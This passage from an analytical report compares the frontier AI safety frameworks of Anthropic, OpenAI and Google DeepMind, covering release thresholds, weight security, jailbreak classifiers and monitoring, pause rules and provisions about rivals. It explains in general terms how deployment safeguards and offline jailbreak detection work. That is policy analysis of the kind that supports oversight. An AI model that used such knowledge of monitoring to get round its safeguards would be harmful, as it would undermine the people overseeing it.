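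OpenAI had little need to settle these questions. OpenAI (2024) printed the Medium limit beside the ratings in its December system card for o1. The *o3-mini System Card* reports that the advisory group recommended an overall pre-safeguard rating of Medium for that model, which was already within the limit. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had not yet been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity.

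### Google DeepMind's four levels

Google DeepMind graded its deployment safeguards from 0 to 3, separately from its five levels of security for model weights. It called the measures illustrative and expected to adapt them to each use.

| Level | Safeguards | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Safety fine-tuning and filters against general misuse | None stated |
| 1: Measures aimed at the critical capability | The industry's usual safeguards, directed at the particular ability, with periodic red-teaming | None stated |
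| 2: Safety case with red-team validation | Similar to level 1, with some protection against misuse inside the company | The safeguards must first meet a target for robustness |
| 3: Prevention of access | Not known | High confidence that nobody can get at the ability at all |

The important step in Google DeepMind's framework is from level 1 to level 2, where the safeguards hardly change but the company has to show that they work before it releases the model. At level 1, red-teamers check the safeguards periodically, and there is no stated consequence for a bad result. At level 2, Google DeepMind would set a target for keeping incidents below a certain number, using a safety case that takes account of the capability and how people will use the model. The red team would then have to show that the safeguards met the target.

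A target for incidents is hard to test. The expected number of incidents is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that beat the safeguards, multiplied by the share of those that end in harm. If there are 2,000 attempts a year, 1% beat the safeguards, and 5% of those lead to an attack, the company should expect one attack a year. A red team can estimate only the share that beat the safeguards. To estimate the other two figures, the company would need to know a great deal about its attackers, and an error in either would change the result as much as an error in the red team's figure.

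This kind of target suits some CCLs better than others. Society can probably absorb a few more automated attacks on poorly defended businesses, so a developer can reasonably set a maximum number and try to stay below it. For a new pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the tolerable expected number over the model's whole life is much less than one, and no red team could confirm from a few weeks of attempts that the model meets that target.

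Level 3 might be the right level for such an ability, but Google DeepMind called the technical means of reaching it "an open research problem". It was honest to include a standard that nobody knew how to meet. Google DeepMind didn't require level 3 for any ability, and if it had, it would have had to keep a model with that ability from the public until the research succeeded. Preventing access completely could also block beneficial uses. Google DeepMind noted that a dangerous ability may be closely tied to a useful one, and that a company may struggle to tell misuse from beneficial use. For example, a filter strict enough to stop every request for help with a pathogen would probably stop many vaccine researchers too.

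### The first ASL-3 release

Anthropic was the first of the three companies to apply its stronger release standard. It announced the safeguards on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) and used them for Claude Opus 4. It released Claude Sonnet 4, a generally less capable model, under ASL-2. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing before any model needed the protections because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold.

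When Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4, it wrote in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities actually required them. Its 2024 policy required the protections unless it could show that a model was far enough below the capability threshold. A footnote in the policy anticipated a possibly long period in which Anthropic could not show that its models were close to a threshold but still could not rule out the risk.

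The new requirements went well beyond refusals, which Anthropic's models already had at ASL-2. In a document on its deployment safeguards, Anthropic described three main measures:

- Classifiers check the model's use in real time and block what Anthropic calls "uses of concern".
- More powerful classifiers work offline, looking for jailbreaks and attempts at them.
- Some users can have access without the blocking classifiers.

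These correspond fairly closely to the 2024 criteria. The first two are layers of defence, and the second also helps Anthropic discover jailbreaks, which it then has to fix. The third is the provision for trusted users. Running the stronger classifiers offline is a compromise, because they can't stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user. The value of a detection therefore depends on how quickly Anthropic acts on it.

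Anthropic was most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which it described as techniques that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most of the questions within a domain. This makes the word "consistently" in the 2024 standard more precise. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and an attacker who has to find a new trick for each question will work slowly and give the classifiers many chances to detect the attempt. But an attacker with some training may need help with only two or three difficult steps, so a jailbreak that answers a tenth of the questions could be enough if it covers those steps.

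### OpenAI's new release test

OpenAI replaced its release test in April 2025, before it had to use the old one on a High model. In the change log to version 2, OpenAI called its previous method of rerunning capability evaluations on the safeguarded model "flawed". The resulting score depended heavily on how testers treated refusals and did not account for good monitoring.

Under the new rule, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Staff list the plausible ways in which the release could lead to that harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure every safeguard and what result is good enough. To protect against malicious users, they have to cover each route with at least one of three claims:

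- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. Possible evidence includes how much effort red-teamers need to succeed.
- **Usage monitoring:** the company can stop misuse before it does unacceptable harm. Testers might measure how many harmful requests the monitors catch, or how long OpenAI takes to patch a known jailbreak.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who get the model won't use it for severe harm. OpenAI might check customers' identities and test whether a banned user can open new accounts.

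OpenAI now treats restricting a model to trusted parties as a safeguard rather than as a reduction in the model's capability, and it has to give evidence that its checks on customers work. The results go into a Safeguards Report, a practice that OpenAI says parallels Anthropic's revised policy. OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release the model, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release.

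OpenAI also dropped the levels Low and Medium because, it wrote, they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is a strange description, since Medium had been the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model. However, a rule for High models does not need a name for the level below.

The main weakness of the new test is the word "sufficiently". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the standard "doesn't really say anything", since one would want to sufficiently minimise the risk at any level of danger. The criticism is fair for the overall standard, but OpenAI must also set a threshold for each safeguard, and an outsider could judge those thresholds if OpenAI published them. The old limit seemed more definite,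 but OpenAI had never made clear how safeguards should affect the score.

The advisory group may also consider what other companies have released. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions improve on Anthropic's 2024 wording, which didn't include them. But under them OpenAI only has to be somewhat safer than a careless competitor, which may not be very safe.

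The new test covers fewer dangers. A model like the one in the persuasion example would no longer face a special release test. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations, but neither requires it to hold back an extraordinarily persuasive model. The release conditions for autonomy also loosened somewhat. A High autonomy score used to block release until safeguards brought it down to Medium, but the specific guidelines now require only security controls for a model rated High in AI self-improvement.

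In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks with tools, as High in biology. Version 2 allowed OpenAI to release the agent at that level, but required High-standard security and, before the agent reached outside users, safeguards against misuse that met the High standard. Under the old framework, OpenAI would have had to bring the agent's score down to Medium before releasing it.

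## How specific the required safeguards were

An outsider can judge some promises much more easily than others. If a company promises to keep its logs for 30 days, an auditor can look up the date of the oldest one. If it promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, the auditor must first find out how much risk the company considers acceptable. The provisions in the four texts fall into four groups, listed here from the easiest to check to the hardest:

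- **Named control.** The company states what it will do, and someone with access to its records could say whether it has done it. One example is Anthropic's 2023 promise to keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days.
- **Outcome test.** The company states what its safeguards must achieve and, ideally, against whom. Anthropic's 2023 rule that non-state attackers must be unlikely to be able to steal the weights is of this kind. Checking it takes expert judgment, and experts could disagree.
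- **Illustrative list.** The company gives examples of what it may do. OpenAI introduced its list of security measures with "This might require", so it could skip every item without breaking its word.
- **Later decision.** The company will choose its safeguards when the time comes. Google DeepMind planned to write a response plan after a model passed its early-warning tests. Before then, an outsider has nothing to check.

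| Text | Weight security | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Outcome test: "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" | Named control: "develop a definition of ASL-4 capabilities" | Outcome test: "fail to elicit information" |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Illustrative list: "This might require" | Outcome test: "a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below" | Outcome test: "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below" |
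| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Later decision: "response plan" | Later decision: "appropriate" | Later decision: "the deployment context" |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Outcome test: "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" | Outcome test: "established it is sufficient for the model" | Outcome test: "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources" |

Some of these entries simplify commitments that mixed required steps with required results. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, set outcome tests for security and release and listed specific controls under them. Its promise to define ASL-4 is the easiest to check, because the policy is public and anyone can see whether it includes the definition. That check doesn't show whether the definition is good.

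Anthropic's 2024 limit on training precisely defines when a pause begins. A model in training counts as comparable to one that needs ASL-3 security if it has at least as much effective compute. But the end of the pause depends on Anthropic's judgment of an outcome, namely whether its security is sufficient.

OpenAI's limits are less precise than their use of a score suggests. They don't specify an adversary, and outsiders can apply them only if OpenAI publishes the score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* that OpenAI had not shared a scorecard for GPT-4o. He thought this was somewhat forgivable, since the model was arguably no stronger at its core than GPT-4, but a bad precedent.

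Anthropic's 2023 appendix listed required controls but left some of them vague. It required a limit on the number of queries for each set of credentials but gave no figure, so even a very high limit would have complied. It also called for "effective" decoy systems and "substantial" security capacity. Anthropic described the appendix as a high-level summary and promised to publish fuller lists of the measures it had implemented once RAND's report on securing model weights came out.

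### The case for naming measures

If a framework names a specific safeguard, outsiders can check it, and the company chooses it before it has a valuable model waiting for release. thezvi made the second point when discussing OpenAI's rule for resuming capabilities work on a Critical model, which required only reasonable assurance that resuming was safe. He thought the decision to resume was the most important one in the framework and that OpenAI should not leave it to such loose wording, because "it is easy to fool oneself in the moment".

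He complained that OpenAI's text was "very vague" in several places. He objected most to the security list, where he did not want the words "might" or "may" at all. He considered the listed measures a bare minimum and thought OpenAI should already have restricted access to its weights and algorithmic secrets. He wanted at least an air gap for a model that could carry out highly effective cyberattacks or get around the company's security. An air gap means that the model's computers have no connection to outside networks, which an auditor could check quickly.

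He found the persuasion category vague too. OpenAI compared a High model to a "country-wide change agent" without saying how many people the model would have to persuade, of what, or under what conditions. He wanted numerical scores such as 2.6, partly because four broad grades are easy to game. If Medium is 2 and High is 3, a company could adjust a model until it scored 2.9 and release it as Medium.

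OpenAI had given some reasons for leaving details open. It called its thresholds speculative, expected to update its evaluations often, and hoped that safeguards designed for one kind of risk would reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". thezvi accepted part of this. When a biologist dismissed the proposed CBRN evaluations as nonsense, thezvi thought the criticism a bit too harsh, because OpenAI was not yet trying to write a procedure that a scientist could follow. In a later post, he still wanted the framework updated but wrote that he appreciated its "concreteness".

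These reasons justify vague capability tests better than they justify vague security requirements. Nobody in 2023 knew how best to measure a model's persuasiveness, but OpenAI could promise a list of approved people and a strict procedure for adding to it without knowing that.

Google DeepMind described its security controls in much more detail than OpenAI did, down to the workstations its developers would use, but it did not say which capabilities would require which controls. One reviewer, thezvi, summed up the problem as "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans". He also repeated an observation by another reviewer, Zach Stein-Perlman, that the word "commit" does not appear in the document.

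Google DeepMind waited because the right safeguards depend on the circumstances. That is a good reason to allow exceptions, but a company can still set a default. thezvi sketched one in a few lines, running from the middle security levels up to the highest and, for the most dangerous models, deletion of the weights. His sketch was half a joke and few companies would adopt it, but it was specific enough for readers to dispute. Google DeepMind published its own recommended security levels less than nine months after the first framework.

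### The case for testing outcomes

A list of specific safeguards can go out of date quickly, because attackers may use methods that nobody knew about when the company wrote it. Anthropic's 2023 example tasks for testing autonomy had a similar weakness. One required a model to plant a hidden behaviour in MPT-7B-Instruct, an open model from that year. Another depended on the format of Anthropic's own programming interface, and Anthropic noted that it would have to rewrite the task if the interface changed much.

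A company can also do everything on a list without making anyone safer. It could keep logs for 30 days and never read them, or require two people to approve access to the weights and let the second approve every request without checking it. thezvi disliked vagueness, but he also warned that a company can easily "check the boxes" and remove the value of the requirements. Anthropic had similarly distinguished in 2023 between a demonstrated failure to extract dangerous help from a model and "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming".

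In an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy comparison of Anthropic's 2023 policy with UK government guidance, Anderson-Samways and colleagues counted the policy's use of targets as one of its strengths. With a target, a company must keep reducing the risk until evaluations find no dangerous capability, rather than just run the evaluations as a purely procedural rule would require. The researchers wanted other companies to set targets too.

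The drawback is that outcomes are hard to observe. Suppose a criminal gang's serious attempt to steal a model would succeed one time in five, and the company faces two such attempts a year. It would have a 64% chance of getting through the year without a theft, although few people would call its security good. A company therefore has to rely on simulated attacks and the opinions of experts, and it usually chooses those experts itself. It can also make the test easier by changing the definition of the attacker, as Anthropic did for insiders in May 2025.

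### Anthropic's move towards criteria

In October 2024 Anthropic described its new ASL-3 requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". Anthropic would specify an overall standard and the criteria for meeting it, instead of particular technical and operational measures, so that it could adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks and possible protections. It also argued that AI was changing too fast for anyone to anticipate the right measures for models far beyond the current ones.

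Anthropic had similar reasons for loosening its rules on capability testing. It found that testing every three months had forced its staff to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and that new research could make a prescribed method obsolete. It dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to justify a precise figure.

When Anthropic announced the revision, it also reported some small breaches of the old policy. In one case, it had finished a set of evaluations three days late. It said that it had used the extra time to improve the evaluations and that the delay posed minimal risk, and it concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. One side of the dispute could argue that such a trivial breach suggests the deadline was the wrong thing to check, while the other could reply that Anthropic could report the breach only because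 the old policy set a specific deadline.

The argument about distant models is stronger for ASL-4 than for ASL-3. Anthropic had begun implementing ASL-3 security measures by September 2023, and it first applied the full standard seven months after the revision, so by October 2024 it must have had a fairly good idea of which controls it would use.

Many of the old controls are still in the revised policy, but mostly as examples. Anthropic now "expects" its security to include controls that let only approved programs run and techniques for deceiving intruders, both of which it required in 2023. On the four-step scale, these have moved from named controls to an illustrative list under an outcome test. The revised policy drops the requirement that more than one person take part in certain sensitive actions. The ASL-2 standard still lists definite measures, such as visitor logs and disk encryption,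 so Anthropic's requirements are now more specific for its less dangerous models than for its more dangerous ones.

In their comparison, published seven months before the revision, Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised Anthropic's maximum response times for jailbreaks and its process for disclosing vulnerabilities. The revision removed some of these measures, replacing the suggested deadline for fixing dangerous flaws with the words "promptly enough" and dropping the promise to share vulnerabilities with other companies.

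They had also asked for outside experts to verify individual evaluation results from ASL-3 onwards. Anthropic's revision introduced a third-party review about once a year, but it would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This fits badly with an outcome-focused standard, because the reviewer can confirm that staff wrote a Safeguards Report and that the right executives approved it, while the company itself decides whether the safeguards work. Anthropic also expected independent experts to test its security, but it promised their findings only to management. It would publish summaries of its own reports with sensitive details removed.

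The revision became more specific on another point that Anderson-Samways and colleagues had raised, about when Anthropic would contact governments. The 2023 policy mentioned consulting them only in an extreme emergency, when Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. In 2024 Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body whenever a model required more than ASL-2 protection, so at least one outsider would know whether it had kept that promise.

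Anthropic could have kept a short list of minimum controls under its new criteria. The list would have caught obvious failures, and the criteria would have covered the rest. Because the board must approve changes to the policy, replacing an outdated control would have taken some extra work. That is a burden for tests that change every few months, but much less of one for a rule on how long to keep logs.

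### Safeguards for an undefined danger

The UK guidance contains 27 recommendations on responsible capability scaling. Anderson-Samways and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy against the ones they thought any such policy needed to reduce catastrophic risk significantly. Their main criticism was that a specific safeguard can still be the wrong one if the company has not specified the danger.

They found its thresholds "not specific enough to be verifiable", because experts could easily disagree about what counts as a significant increase in the risk of misuse. They could not tell whether the proposed safeguards were adequate without knowing the level or type of risk. For instance, a significant increase in the risk of cyberattacks would almost certainly call for different safeguards from a significant increase in the risk of biological attacks.

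Their tentative solution was to define the thresholds numerically. Anthropic would set its ASL-4 threshold within the range of risks that other industries treat as the maximum tolerable, and its ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. At the most lenient end of that range, a model would reach ASL-4 if, before safeguards, it added a risk of one catastrophe per ten thousand years, and ASL-3 if it added a risk of one per million years.

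These figures are precise but would be very hard to verify. Nobody can observe a risk of one in a million years, so a company would have to estimate it and could choose the assumptions that suited it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure, and suggested using qualitative thresholds as well. They also thought a government or industry body should eventually set standard thresholds, which would at least stop each company from choosing its own.

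Their request for separate thresholds was easier to meet. They acknowledged that Anthropic had already committed to defining threats and evaluations for each field, and the 2024 revision included a separate threshold for CBRN weapons. That revision was therefore more specific about one of the main dangers, though less specific about the safeguards. Anthropic left both the threshold and the safeguards for cyberattacks to a later version.

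OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar mixture. The safeguards for a High model must pass an outcome test, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. In its policy effective February 2026, Anthropic put its notes on the ASLs in an appendix. The main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. They also include rules on how to select outside reviewers for those reports and what the reviews should contain.

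## What was required when no adequate safeguard was ready

Each company needed a rule for what to do if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, because security projects run late and a training run can produce a more capable model than anyone forecast. Anthropic wrote a detailed rule in 2023 and a more flexible one in 2024. Google DeepMind left itself a choice of responses, and OpenAI specified no consequence for one important kind of delay.

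### Anthropic's pause of 2023

In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing scaling, or delaying the release of new models, whenever it could scale faster than it could meet its own safety requirements. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computation, so the company could not avoid a pause by achieving the same gains through better training methods.

Staff had to pause training if a model triggered the warning tests for the next safety level and the containment measures for that level were not in place. They then had to work out whether the model was close to the next level or the tests had been too cautious. A separate rule covered models that customers were already using.

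| What Anthropic found | What it had to do |
|---|---|
| The tests were too cautious, and the model was not close to the next level | Write new tests and update the policy before continuing training |
| The model was close to the next level | Keep training paused until it had defined that level and implemented its containment measures |
| The model had already passed the next level during training | Lock down access to the weights immediately, consider deleting them, then investigate the failure and change the policy |
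| A released model could pass the warning tests after all | Stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks |

Anthropic wrote the tests and would also decide whether they were too strict, but the policy limited its discretion to choose the first outcome. A test counted as too cautious only if it left more than the planned sixfold safety margin, and the board had to approve the change to the policy. Training stayed paused in the meantime, so managers could not quietly loosen a test in the middle of a run.

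The second outcome meant the scheme was working as intended. Anthropic expected to train models that just barely passed the warning tests and then to wait. The third outcome meant the scheme had failed, and the company had to act immediately on the weights it already had only in this case. The chief executive, the head of information security and others would meet to decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights.

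The policy set no standard for deciding whether to delete a model's weights. Deleting every copy rules out a later theft but destroys something very expensive. At least one of the people deciding would also be responsible for the company's commercial success. A fixed rule, such as requiring deletion unless staff could move the weights offline within a week, would have reduced the temptation to keep a dangerous model.

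Anthropic's requirements were least strict for models it had already released. Existing customers would keep their access unless the company found a safety emergency, and even then it would add only the minimum safeguards needed to continue the service responsibly. It expected to rarely have to withdraw a model, because it had designed the warning tests to trigger at a slightly lower level of ability than the one it was worried about. That is reasonable as long as staff don't underestimate a model's ability by more than this safety margin. If they do, closing the service to new customers would do little, since an attacker might already have an account.

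Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training, or a long delay between training and release. Its partners would keep the models they already had, which would bring in some revenue while staff built the missing safeguards. The policy did not specify how long a pause the company should be able to afford, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had saved enough. Still, the promise matters because a company is unlikely to pause for longer than its money will last, and none of the other three texts includes any financial preparation.

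The one exception was an extreme emergency, in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, at a time when AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would act only after consulting governments, and would explain its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the catastrophic risk posed by other models did not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

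### Interim measures in 2024

In the October 2024 revision, interim measures replaced a pause as the first response. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard but be faster or simpler to introduce.

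If a required safeguard wasn't ready, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures, but they had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For security, one example was storing the model's weights on an isolated network used for nothing else. For deployment, Anthropic might block some answers, make its automated monitoring more sensitive, or switch to a less capable model for questions in the dangerous field. If several options were safe enough, the company would choose the one that changed the customer's experience least.

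This fixed a weakness in a simple pause, which does not protect a model that already exists. If a company stops training but leaves the weights where they were, a thief can steal them as easily as before. Moving the weights to an isolated network within a week would protect them far better.

A temporary measure could match the full standard, probably because an isolated network can protect one model that hardly anyone uses. The full standard, by contrast, covers audits, staffing and suppliers, and has to work for models that many people use every day. Anthropic required a Safeguards Report before it could conclude that it had met the full standard, but for interim measures it mentioned only a plan. It also set no deadline for replacing the temporary safeguards with permanent ones.

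If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would impose stronger restrictions. It would withdraw a released model and replace it with one below the capability threshold until it could meet the deployment standard. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. As written, this was stricter than the 2023 policy, under which Anthropic would only consider deletion and existing customers would usually keep their access.

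Anthropic expected to need these restrictions rarely, because interim protections were available. That is probably right, but partly because of a conflict of interest. The two people who decided whether an interim measure was good enough would also have to accept the loss of a valuable model if they rejected it.

Interim measures such as an isolated network might let Anthropic keep a dangerous model, but the company still could not train another with equal or greater capabilities until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. The revision dropped the promise to prepare the company's finances for a pause. Instead, Anthropic promised to warn people inside the company that pauses might happen and to run exercises for incidents such as a pause, a breach involving model weights or a severe jailbreak.

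### A choice at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind said it would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols" if a model passed the company's early-warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready. Its example of an additional protocol was a more precise early-warning test.

Both options were meant to ensure that no model reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL) without appropriate security, and that Google DeepMind did not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate deployment safeguards. A better test can serve that aim if the first one was too sensitive, as in the first of Anthropic's four outcomes. However, Anthropic had to stop training while it investigated and change its policy before it resumed, whereas Google DeepMind could keep training while it wrote the new test. If the model improved faster than the staff worked, they might not learn that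 the first warning was correct until the model had crossed the threshold.

The framework had no instructions for that case. It did not mention locking down or deleting the weights, or withdrawing a released model that turned out to be more capable than expected. Staff would have to put any such measures in the response plan they wrote at the time.

### OpenAI's missing consequence

OpenAI set three baselines in December 2023. The first two barred it from releasing a model that scored above Medium risk after safeguards, and from further developing one that still scored Critical. The third required OpenAI to have hardened its defences against theft by the time a model reached High risk before safeguards, but OpenAI did not say what would happen if those defences weren't ready.

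OpenAI could break its security rule while complying with the other two baselines, and nothing in the framework would require it to stop anything. The limit on development could not apply, because a model that scored High before safeguards would not score Critical after them. The limit on release depended on how dangerous the model was to use, which stronger protection for the weights would not change.

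OpenAI may have overlooked the need for a rule on what to do if security measures weren't ready in time. It knew that hardening security takes time, and planned to forecast risks and keep an internal "preparedness roadmap" so that it could start early. The Safety Advisory Group could also tell OpenAI's leadership to speed up security work. These steps made a delay less likely, but forecasts of AI capabilities can be wrong, so the framework still needed such a rule.

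OpenAI required a stop in some cases, though it called pausing "the last resort (but potentially necessary)". Its advisory group was to recommend measures that were as targeted and undisruptive as possible without compromising safety. The chief executive or a designee made the final decision and could do so without the group's participation, but the board could reverse it.

OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test how its responses would hold up under business and cultural pressures. This was a good idea, since those pressures are a likely reason for a company to ignore its own rule. In April 2025 OpenAI gave continuous red-teaming priority over the drills. Red-teaming tests the safeguards, but not whether managers would stop a profitable project.

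The 2025 version also left a gap at High, because OpenAI promised to halt development only at Critical. OpenAI did require security controls while a High model was in development, and it promised to begin work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. In its later framework for legal compliance, OpenAI wrote that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable. This suggests that a model with unacceptable risk would have to wait, but OpenAI did not say so directly.

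### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, after Google DeepMind had published its framework, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

This requirement was clearer than Google DeepMind's rule because it did not offer additional protocols as an alternative. It also covered both development and release, whereas OpenAI's framework restricted development only at the Critical level. But each company still chose its own thresholds, and nobody defined the extreme case. OpenAI could argue that its existing rule already complied because Critical was the relevant threshold for development.

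The promise also concerned safeguards that a company *cannot* apply, so a company whose safeguards were six months late could argue that it was not yet in the extreme case. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its revised policy helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, and its rules on deletion and training do cover such a delay.

### Six months without the required security

Suppose a company has just finished training the model from the earlier biology example, which can help someone who has taken only an introductory course make a known biological threat. Tests reveal this ability in the first week. The safeguards against misuse will be ready in two months, and the required security for the weights in six.

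| Text | Week one | Until the security is ready | Earliest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Lock down the weights and consider deleting them | No further training of the model; earlier models stay available | After six months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Hold back the release and start hardening security | Development may continue | After two months, on a literal reading |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Write a response plan | Hold development or deployment, or use additional protocols | Not clear, possibly after two months |
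| Anthropic, October 2024 | Approve interim measures, or delete the weights | No training of equally or more capable models | After six months, or perhaps earlier with interim measures |

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic's warning tests should have caught this model during training, when a pause would have been enough. Now that the model has passed the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic must secure the weights and decide whether to delete them. The policy describes the containment measures as "required to store model weights", so strictly speaking, the company should not even possess the model for those six months. If it keeps the model, it must also find out how the tests failed and change the policy. After two months the model may be ready to pass its expert red-teaming, but the company must still wait for the security measures to be ready.

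At OpenAI the model scores High before safeguards, so the company has missed its security deadline on the first day. OpenAI might immediately limit access to a short list of people. It can also keep improving the model, or train a stronger one, as long as the score after safeguards stays below Critical. Two months later the deployment safeguards bring the score down to Medium, and the release rule now allows deployment. The advisory group would surely notice that the security was still missing, and the leadership might well wait. But the rules would not require them to, and by then they would have a finished model and customers who wanted it.

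For Google DeepMind, even the length of the delay is uncertain, because the company had not said which security level the ability required. It would be six months late if the response plan specified a high level, but on time if the plan specified a level it already met. A more precise early-warning test would not help once the model has reached the CCL, so the company would probably have to put something on hold. However, the framework makes release conditional on deployment safeguards and does not separately mention security, so the company might be able to release the model after two months.

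Under its policy in October 2024, Anthropic would have had to treat the model as over the threshold, notify a US government body and protect the weights quickly, probably on an isolated network. These steps might have started after the first week, because the policy allowed about a month for a full assessment. The company could not have trained an equally capable model until the permanent security was ready.

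The release date is harder to work out. Anthropic normally had to implement all the required safeguards before deploying such a model, but several of its examples of interim measures are for models in use. The company could therefore argue for an early release if an interim security measure gave the same assurance as the full standard. An isolated network would not help, because customers need to reach the model from outside. Anthropic would need another measure that protected a model in public use as well as the full standard did. If it could put one in place in two months, it probably would not need six to meet the standard itself.

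### If a rival doesn't wait

A six-month pause in scaling can put a company far behind its competitors. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a company that paused for six months would fall about sixfold (the square root of 35) behind a competitor that continued at the usual pace, although it could still do research that did not need a larger model. Anthropic and OpenAI both made some allowance for rivals in their rules.

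| Text | What must happen first | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI can help to stop it | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
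| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this | Adjust its safeguards for that capability | Do not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival |

Anthropic's 2023 version did not accept a careless competitor as an excuse for inadequate safeguards. A year later, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards in response to such a competitor, because its own model would then add little to the risk. It could do so even before the competitor's model existed, if the competitor was on track to pass a threshold imminently. OpenAI required confirmation that the competitor had developed or released the model, and promised to share information showing that its own safeguards were still stronger.

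The reasoning about added risk works better for misuse than for accidents. If terrorists can already get the same help from an unprotected model, a second unprotected model may give them little more. But if two companies each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one accident is almost 4%, so the second company nearly doubles the danger. Anthropic did not limit its provision to misuse, although one of its two thresholds concerned automated AI research.

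OpenAI's first condition, that it may not meaningfully increase the overall risk, guards against this at least in principle. Its promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is weaker than it appears. If the worst developer has no safeguards, the next can have slightly more than none, and a third slightly more than that. If every company followed only that promise, all of them could end up with far weaker safeguards than they originally committed to.

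### The end of Anthropic's unconditional pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic explained why in the introduction to version 3.1, which followed in April. It argued that the overall risk depends on what several developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe.

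Anthropic therefore separated its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever anyone else does, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". It also made commitments meant to keep it in line with those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

New documents replaced some of the old constraints. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for its safeguards and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as hard commitments. In its Risk Reports, it explains whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. The earlier policy had instead promised to keep risks below acceptable levels. Weighing risks against benefits lets a company accept a higher risk if it expects large benefits, and Anthropic has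 an obvious interest in judging the benefits to be large.

Anthropic gives the same reasons in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The biology model would therefore still get strong safeguards, and a six-month delay is unlikely because Anthropic has already built them.

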